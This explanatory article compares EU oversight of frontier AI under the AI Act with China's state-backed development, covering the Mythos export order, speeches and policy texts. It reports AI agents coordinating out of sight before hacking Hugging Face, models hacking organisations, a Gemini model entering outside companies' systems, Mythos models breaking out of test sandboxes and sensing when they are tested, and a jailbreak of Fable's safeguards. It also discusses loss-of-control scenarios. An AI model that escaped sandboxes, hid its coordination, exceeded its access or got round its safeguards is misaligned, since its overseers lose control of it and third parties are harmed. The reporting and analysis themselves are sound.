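# Oversight of frontier AI in Europe and state-backed AI development in China

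## Frontier AI, the bodies that oversee it, and the events of 2026 behind the dispute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A handful of companies build such models, most of them in the United States and some in China, and governments now treat the models as a matter of public safety and national security. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and in August 2026 the European Commission began to enforce its rules for the most capable models. China funds, steers and protects its leading developers, and it also regulates them under its own system. People often describe Europe as restraining AI while China races ahead with it. Some of the evidence for judging that description is well documented, and some rests on the word of unnamed officials.

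### Terms

The models that count as frontier models change as better ones appear. Claude Fable 5.2, which the San Francisco company Anthropic released in November 2026, is now a frontier model, and the best model of 2024 no longer is. The AI Act uses a broader term, "general-purpose AI model", for models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Many general-purpose models are far less capable than frontier models.

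A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the models. Multiverse Computing, a company in San Sebastián, builds its Quasar models from GLM, an open-weight family from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It compresses GLM, measures and reduces its political bias, and adapts it to the AI Act's requirements (Multiverse Computing, 2026). Open weights also limit what a regulator can do after release, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

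Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer could put a million programming questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the questions and answers, gaining part of the rival's skill without repeating its research. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is over distilling another company's. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, of improperly training on Claude's outputs, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

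Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a hypothetical case, engineers try to shut down an AI agent whose task is to keep a website online, but the agent has already copied itself to servers they cannot find. No failure on that scale has come to light, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) recounts two smaller ones. OpenAI disclosed in August that AI agents had coordinated for months on unnoticed message boards before hacking the research platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked three organisations.

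Developers also test for this tendency. Anthropic ran its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The model could solve most of them only by breaking out. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released five months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.

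### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and enforces some of them directly, including the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office enforces those rules and can evaluate models, demand information from developers, require corrective measures and impose sanctions. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the office has more than 125 staff. They include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and they work across six units. Only one unit is named for AI safety, and several of the others exist to promote the European AI industry.

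The United Kingdom is outside the EU and relies instead on the AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests new models, often before release. The institute is not a regulator and depends on developers for access to their models, which they do not always give.

China has no single counterpart to the AI Office. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and online content, and developers register public chatbots with it before launch. The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, is also involved in industrial policy and foreign investment. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service and also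 handles counter-espionage at home. In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led talks with developers on whether to limit foreign access to China's best models, and officials from the planning commission attended. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, bases its account of those talks on three unnamed people.

The comparison between Europe and China also involves the United States, because the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) are American. The frontier models that the AI Office supervises therefore usually come from foreign companies, and Chinese developers measure themselves against American ones. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security firm 360, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos, Anthropic's model line for security work. The Business Times reports that Chinese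 open-weight models typically trail the best American systems and compete on price, although The Straits Times described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as coming close to those systems.

### Degrees of state involvement

People who say the Chinese state is "behind" a model can mean very different things. Four grades of state involvement help distinguish these meanings. An invented developer in Hangzhou, called Blue Heron, serves as an example.

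- *State-run*: a ministry owns Blue Heron, appoints its director and pays its researchers as public employees.
- *State-directed*: Blue Heron is a private company, but a planning agency sets its goals. Officials tell it to drop a consumer chatbot and train a model for chip design by the end of the year, and it does.
- *State-funded*: the city government holds a tenth of the shares and pays half of the electricity bill. The founders still choose what to build.
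- *State-aligned*: the founders run the company and nobody gives them an order. They switch to Chinese-made chips anyway, because they want public contracts and know what the government would like to see.

A company can fall into more than one grade, and each grade requires different evidence. A subsidy or a shareholding leaves a record. Direction is much harder to establish from outside, because it requires knowing who made a particular decision and what would have happened if the company had refused. Alignment is harder still, because a company that does what the state wants may have wanted the same thing anyway.

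### The arrival of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company attributed the model's ability to find security flaws to its general ability to understand and change complex code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across critical infrastructure. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave access, under the name Project Glasswing, to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

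The AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which is useful because a company's claims about its own product deserve some caution. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on them. The institute also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

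The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered, though there are many of these. It said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new countries included seven EU member states, France and Germany among them, as well as the UK, India and Japan, according to a Financial Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*.

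China was not among the countries named. Anthropic had already blocked its services to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, citing US national security. The Business Times reported that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for ordinary purposes. Two of Reuters' sources said the Chinese authorities feared that the US government might use the model against China's interests. All of these people spoke anonymously, but Chinese state media have voiced similar worries in public.

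### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received an export control directive from the US government. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and US rules can also treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg later described it as a requirement to obtain licences before supplying foreign entities.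 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

This was the first known case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

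The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, and much of what is public about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in minimising it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases. It still said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in statute.

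### Who has access in December 2026

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that put the number at around 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

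Foreign institutions waited longer for Mythos. Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Negotiations over the scope of that access dragged on, and the June order complicated them. The Commission could confirm only in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. A newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed by then, but ENISA did not get it. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get it either, according to one unnamed person, though the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November.

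Fable 5.2 is now broadly available. Mythos 5.2 is available only to applicants whom Anthropic has vetted, through one programme for the life sciences and another for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security work. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to individual researchers as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days. The middle tier is for teams authorised to test systems by attacking them. The highest covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government. Data Ingenious, a software firm in Jaipur, announced in November that it had Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), though it did not say at which tier. So the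 blanket bar on foreigners is gone. Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-controlled companies predates these events.

Europeans could conclude from the three weeks that their access to frontier models depended on Washington, since one letter from there had cut off every European customer the same day and no European authority had any part in the decision. Beijing could take the same events as evidence that the United States regards its best models as strategic assets to keep out of foreign hands.

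### Where the views part

Four questions divide those who want Europe to keep its AI rules, those who defend China's approach, and those who think China's progress means no one can slow down much.

1. What can European law make a developer do, when most of the developers at the frontier are American and can delay or withhold a model from Europe?
2. How far does the Chinese state direct frontier development, as opposed to funding it or relying on companies to fall into line?
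3. How strictly does China oversee the safety of its own models, and does that oversight reach dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control, or mainly political content?
4. How large is the gap between the best Chinese and American models, and is it small enough that a pause on one side would hand the lead to the other, or make an agreement between them impossible?

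## The European case for binding oversight of frontier AI

Defenders of Europe's rules mostly begin their argument with the companies and address China later. They think frontier AI firms cannot slow down or test their models properly on their own, even where their leaders would like to, so a public authority has to set terms that bind all of them. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, both made similar arguments in autumn 2026.

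### Von der Leyen's address and Virkkunen's interviews

Von der Leyen gave her *State of the Union 2026 Address* to the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 16 September. Much of it concerned independence, including from Russian gas and Chinese raw materials. On AI, she first warned that models now in development would allow hacking on a level nobody had thought possible, and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned of self-improving models, which help build more capable versions of themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she treated recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments as an early sign of worse to come.

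Von der Leyen then cited the industry's own statements. A week earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to advance capabilities more slowly so that safety work can catch up. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. She told the Parliament that politicians should speak about the danger as plainly as the people who build the models do.

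Von der Leyen's proposals were milder than her warnings. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech's initiatives, lists a meeting with the main frontier labs on how Europe can support their efforts to slow down, and continued work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. She named Canada and the United Kingdom among those partners, but set no date for the meeting with the labs. She pointed to the AI Act for binding force, calling it crucial because it puts the EU "in a position to help shape global efforts" (quoted in Eunews' *AI and climate*, 2026).

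The speech annoyed some people who favour regulation. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the directness but said Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Uuk said Brussels also had no answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Both spoke to Soares and Jahangir for *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (2026).

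At an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that global competition was so intense that companies were not putting enough time and resources into testing, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. She said much the same in an interview with the Polish broadcaster TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, and added that in several incidents developers had been unable to control their own services. She also predicted that countries that do not want to regulate AI will come back to it very quickly, because without guardrails they risk very serious incidents. She thinks today's risks are mainly in cybersecurity, and that biological weapons and terrorists' access to advanced models could become risks later.

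That prediction has some historical support. In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. But waiting for an incident can mean that people die before the law changes, and a government legislating after a disaster may not choose rules like Europe's.

### The steps of the argument

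The first premise is that competition rewards haste. Suppose two developers would each spend three more months on testing if the other did too. A developer that waits alone loses customers to its rival, so both release early. A rule that binds both removes the penalty for waiting. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown fit this account, since each was already free to slow down alone. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that even staff at the labs feel powerless to control the pace. A sceptic can reply that market leaders often like rules that their challengers will struggle to meet, which is a fair reason to discount some of what the executives say.

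Another argument for binding oversight is that outsiders bear the harm. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies that were not part of the cybersecurity test it was running in, partly by guessing credentials. A developer that gains from a fast release and bears only part of the harm from an accident will take more risk than the public would choose. Economists make the same point about a factory that pollutes a river.

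People disagree about how bad the harm might get, even within the EU's own institutions. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the incidents so far "early warning shots" from systems that are not yet very powerful. Juhan Lepassaar, the head of the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, thinks people overstate the danger of agents escaping human control. In ERR News' *EU cybersecurity chief*, he blames the people who set the agents up carelessly or gave them too much freedom. If Lepassaar is right, there is less reason to slow development but still good reason to require testing, which is meant to catch such carelessness.

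The third premise, that nobody can enforce voluntary promises, is a little too strong, because customers can leave a company that breaks its word and injured parties can sometimes sue. But no authority can fine a developer for dropping a safety pledge when a rival moves ahead, unless a law backs the pledge. In Dublin, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for such laws, including a duty to report incidents, and remarked that a carton of milk is subject to more safety rules than AI. Von der Leyen's planned meeting with the labs is also voluntary, so this premise is a reason not to rely on it.

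Finally, the EU can set conditions for entry to its market of about 450 million people. A company that wants to sell there has to accept EU law wherever its headquarters are. The Commission also plans to build up its capacity to evaluate models before they reach the European market, according to To Vima's *EU Unveils Action Plan for Safe AI Use and Cyber Resilience*. The case for binding oversight depends mostly on this market power, because without it Europe would have no means of acting on the other arguments, even if they were all correct.

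### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how companies adopt EU rules worldwide, even where no government requires it. They do so when one global standard costs less than several local ones. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere, since a separate European iPhone would have made little sense. According to Bradford, the effect requires a big market, a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules, and companies that cannot escape by moving elsewhere and would find it impractical to split their product by region.

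Apple has also shown how the effect fails. When EU law required it to allow rival app stores in 2024, it opened the iPhone to them in the EU but kept it closed in most other places. Apple could do this because a software setting is easier to vary by country than a metal port.

A frontier model resembles the port in some respects and the app store in others. Training one costs so much that no developer would train a separate model for Europe. If European rules lead a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to guard its weights better against theft, people outside Europe benefit too. But a developer can vary release dates, filters and access by region. In 2024 Meta withheld its newest multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, and complained that regulation there was unpredictable. Developers can now also choose their customers one by one, as Anthropic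 does by vetting applicants for Mythos 5.2.

For the Brussels effect to hold at the frontier, then, at least four things would have to be true:

- European revenue would have to be worth more to a developer than the cost of complying, including the cost of any delay.
- The AI Office would have to be able to tell whether a developer had complied. Virkkunen concedes that the most advanced models are getting harder to evaluate, and that the work takes time and a high level of expertise.
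- The duties would have to concern the model itself, so that a developer could not meet them with a version made only for Europe.
- The danger would have to come from models that companies sell in Europe, or at least intend to.

The fourth looks the least secure. Self-improvement, the danger von der Leyen stressed, happens inside the laboratory, where a company could use a model for months to build its successor before offering either to a European customer. Soares reports that legal experts already question how far the EU's powers reach in the recent agent incidents. Chinese open-weight models are also difficult to regulate, because a developer with no office or sales in Europe has little to lose there. European companies can then end up doing the compliance work, as Multiverse Computing does when it adapts Z.ai's GLM to the AI Act. On this reasoning, the Brussels effect could plausibly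 spread European testing and documentation practices, but it is much less likely to slow developers down.

### Britain's version

The British government agrees with most of this assessment of the risks but has so far declined to adopt binding rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, quotes the institute's finding that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up development. The institute also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham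 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute called its own forecast highly uncertain.

Burnham wants international principles, set out in a proposed "Manchester Compact", before a dedicated British AI bill. For now, he is asking companies to be open about risks and offering them the institute's help with independent testing. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the domestic measures. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A cybersecurity bill would require essential services to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours, but this duty would not apply to the developers of AI models.

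Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had gone further in September, asking for an AI bill and a single regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called British law on AI patchy and objected that developers can pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. The committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so its report supports binding law but has little on loss of control. Its chair, Alex Sobel, also criticised the EU by implication, saying in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that nowhere in the world has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose.

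Burnham's order of work has some merit, since a British law alone would reach fewer customers than a European one. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain more direct leverage over one frontier developer than the EU has over any. Burnham also admitted that the world could not wait for the G20 summit of November 2027.

### The objections

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, asked in Dublin for a "balance" that would not slow innovation too much. Many investors go further and say that Europe's rules drive money away. Von der Leyen replies that Europe will never unlock AI's possibilities unless it deals with the risks, because hospitals and factories will not adopt systems they cannot trust. She also said that European deep-tech start-ups were on track to attract record venture capital in 2026. That figure is weak evidence against the investors' claim, because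 it covers much more than AI and nobody knows what the total would have been under lighter rules.

Some Europeans want the rules delayed or simplified. Sweden's prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. Weeks later the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the Paris AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission partly met these requests with its "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments, and the last parts of the Act now take effect only in 2028. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, accuses von der Leyen of praising guardrails while her Commission helps the industry dismantle them. Her defenders can answer that the postponed duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and that enforcement against the most capable models began in August 2026. The delay has still shown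 companies that they can get European deadlines postponed by applying pressure.

The US government complains that European digital rules target American firms. Vice-President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In response to the complaint, Virkkunen can cite the Commission's recent requests for information. Those on safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and she confirmed that Chinese firms as well as OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions. The burden falls mostly on American companies because they lead the field. Trump's threat is harder to answer, because Europe needs both American chips and American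 models.

### Dependence, and Europe's plans for its own models

The day after the address, sceptics in the European Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). A regulator that bars a model also deprives its own hospitals, banks and network defenders of it. The US order against Anthropic in June illustrated this. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said Europe could not "rely on the goodwill of certain partners" (ICTbusiness, *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*). Von der Leyen was more conciliatory at the G7 summit, telling leaders that Europe and America use each other's trusted technology and have a mutual interest in safe access to the best models (Hürriyet Daily News).

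The Commission's two main officials on AI, von der Leyen and Virkkunen, differ somewhat on how to make Europe less dependent on foreign AI. In 2025 the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. A year later von der Leyen said Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it, and promised plans in November for industrial AI in five areas, including health and advanced manufacturing. She added that Europe needs more computing power and some AI capabilities of its own, particularly for national security. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most important thing is to speed up work on European base models, the general models on which products are built, so that Europe does not depend on Chinese and American ones. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface takes a position between them. Lemke told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does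 not need to win the race to build the largest models, but needs enough technical depth to keep an advantage in applied AI. That depth also matters for oversight, because people who have never built such a model will find it harder to judge one.

Ziegler writes in *Wer schützt Europa vor KI-Auswüchsen?* that more than €200 billion is to go into AI in Europe, and that 19 "AI factories", computing centres that serve start-ups and researchers, are open or under construction. When von der Leyen announced the €200 billion in February 2025, companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and €20 billion was for "gigafactories", much larger centres meant for training advanced models. The total covers AI of every kind, so it does not show how much Europe will spend on frontier models.

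The project closest to that goal is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to develop large-scale, sovereign European models. The European Commission launched it in February 2026 at the AI summit in India. The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to triple computing capacity in the EU. In September von der Leyen promised new ways to combine public and private money for start-ups, but Help Net Security noted that she gave no figures for that or for the extra computing power. Mistral, the best-known European developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. As of December 2026, no European company has a model that matches the best American ones. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute's European branch says the EU takes digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but has not effectively reduced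 its dependence.

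## The Chinese leadership's case for rapid development under state control

China's leaders also worry about relying on foreign AI, so they want to develop their own as quickly as possible. They argue that AI will drive the next phase of economic growth, that a country that falls behind in it becomes vulnerable, and that the state can keep the technology controllable while spreading it through the economy. The texts that make this case differ in authority. A speech by Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, sets policy. An article by a minister, or in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, shows what senior people can argue in public. A commentary on the journal's website commits the leadership to much less.

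### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called AI a new engine of growth, and his first recommendation was that countries encourage open source and use the technology in every industry. His second, on security, was for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.

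A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) described that sentence as a veiled criticism of the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. The Manus order and the reported talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models suggest that Beijing does not always meet the standard itself.

Xi also said that governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. But she warns, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that never criticises the Party, resists hackers and runs on Chinese chips would be controllable in all these senses but could still pursue a goal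 its developers never intended.

Arcesati sees one hint that Xi had the deeper problem in mind. He distinguished "inherent" risks, which could include flaws in a model's design, from "secondary" ones. She does not think the speech is conclusive. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks, so its prominence in July was a change.

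Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. Two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary in the Party journal Qiushi, expanded on this, arguing that AI development stagnates without speed and is reckless without stability. It also argued, much as von der Leyen does, that clear rules give companies the confidence to invest. The dangers it named were biased algorithms, filter bubbles, misuse of data and a widening development gap. A state can address all of these by regulating companies, without knowing much about how a frontier model works inside.

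### Falling behind as a danger

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out the security side of the argument on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration manages. He called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of global technological competition. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* gives his six risks in order:

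1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and armies of bots to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare".
2. AI makes it cheaper to find software flaws and write malware. Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information.
4. Countries that lead in AI use export controls, technical standards and closed models to keep others behind.
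5. AI outruns the existing system of rules and supervision.
6. AI changes warfare, where it has moved from a supporting role to a central one.

The Chinese leadership's first concern is regime security. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* quotes Chen as writing that abuse of AI by adversaries could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out that he did not mention human extinction. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concludes that Beijing sees foreign models as a direct threat and approaches AI safety as a contest. Chen's focus on adversaries may partly reflect his job, since his ministry is responsible for catching spies. The Cyberspace Administration's 2025 risk framework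 went further than Chen and described a future AI that competes with humanity for control.

Chen's fourth risk explains why Chinese officials can see rapid development as a way to make China safer. If American companies have the best tools for finding software flaws and the US government decides who may use them, Chinese banks and power companies will learn of their weaknesses after their attackers do. The American order against Anthropic in June made this worry concrete. According to Mint, the Chinese government was alarmed by Mythos and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and Z.ai said in August that it had done so.

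This argument works well for dangers from other countries but less well for dangers from the model itself. A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would help defend Chinese networks, but if such models tend to break out of their test environments, China would have that problem too.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an article on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. In a sentence that drew attention abroad, Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. "Intelligence explosion" usually means a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some Chinese readers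 understood it that way.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the article does not call for slowing down and that some may take it as the journal's own view.

Those who see a shift in policy can cite a series of statements. Xi raised loss of control in January, in a discussion of future technologies with the Politburo, and again in July. A week after the Shanghai speech, the *Qiushi* website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary that discussed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and wrote that more and more people consider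 the risk real. The printed journal published a similar warning in November.

But Qing's sentence follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and Qing concludes that no country can handle such risks alone. Two weeks later Zhang (2026), the head of a provincial academy, wrote about AI safety in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. That article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, mentioned loss of control briefly and did not mention human survival. The subject was also not new to the Party press. In February China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an English version of a *People's Daily* interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the heading "Better slow than sorry". The November article probably widened what people inside the system can say about AI, but there is little sign so far that it changed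 what the government asks of developers.

### Adoption in factories, hospitals and schools

The government's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread the use of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan in August 2025. It set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In factories, the plan promotes robots on production lines and software that schedules work or predicts breakdowns. It also promotes AI-assisted diagnosis, especially in local clinics that lack specialists, and AI tutors and teaching assistants in schools.

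Part of the motive is demographic. China has a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce, and Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks officials who support robotics probably have this in mind. Yang Jianlei adds an industrial argument in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in Hongqi Wengao, another Party journal. Yang admits that China lacks the best training chips and has been better at following than at inventing. But China has plentiful electricity and millions of manufacturers, and Yang expects the manufacturers' practical problems to drive improvements in models and chips, so that China need not copy the West's heavy spending on computing power.

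That may hold for industrial robots, but it is less convincing for frontier models, because Anthropic attributed Mythos's skill at finding security flaws to a general ability with code. Factory data would do little to build that ability.

Fast adoption has its own risks. By March 2025 at least 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using models from the Hangzhou developer DeepSeek, and medical researchers in China warned that this was too soon, because the models can give plausible but wrong answers. Zhou Tianyong, an economist who was once a senior researcher at the Central Party School, also questions the promised economic benefits. He argues in *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform* that AI saves money by replacing workers and premises, and that the savings go to whoever owns the technology. A factory that replaces half its staff may produce more, but the people it dismissed buy less.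 AI therefore supports growth only if it creates more income than it displaces. If Zhou is right, the official case for developing AI quickly is much weaker.

### Whether Beijing wants general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Many American laboratories say they aim to build it, and for years foreign observers took some comfort in thinking that Beijing wanted useful products instead. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng likens the American pursuit of superhuman AI to a quest for divine enlightenment and praises China's practical path. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, and Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked AI strategy institute, have made similar arguments for using AI widely.

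The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". It lists general-purpose large models separately, so the phrase cannot simply mean versatile software. Qian still describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not committed to it, and notes that the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out. A writer for The Wire China goes further and calls it a misconception that the emphasis on adoption shows a lack of interest in AGI.

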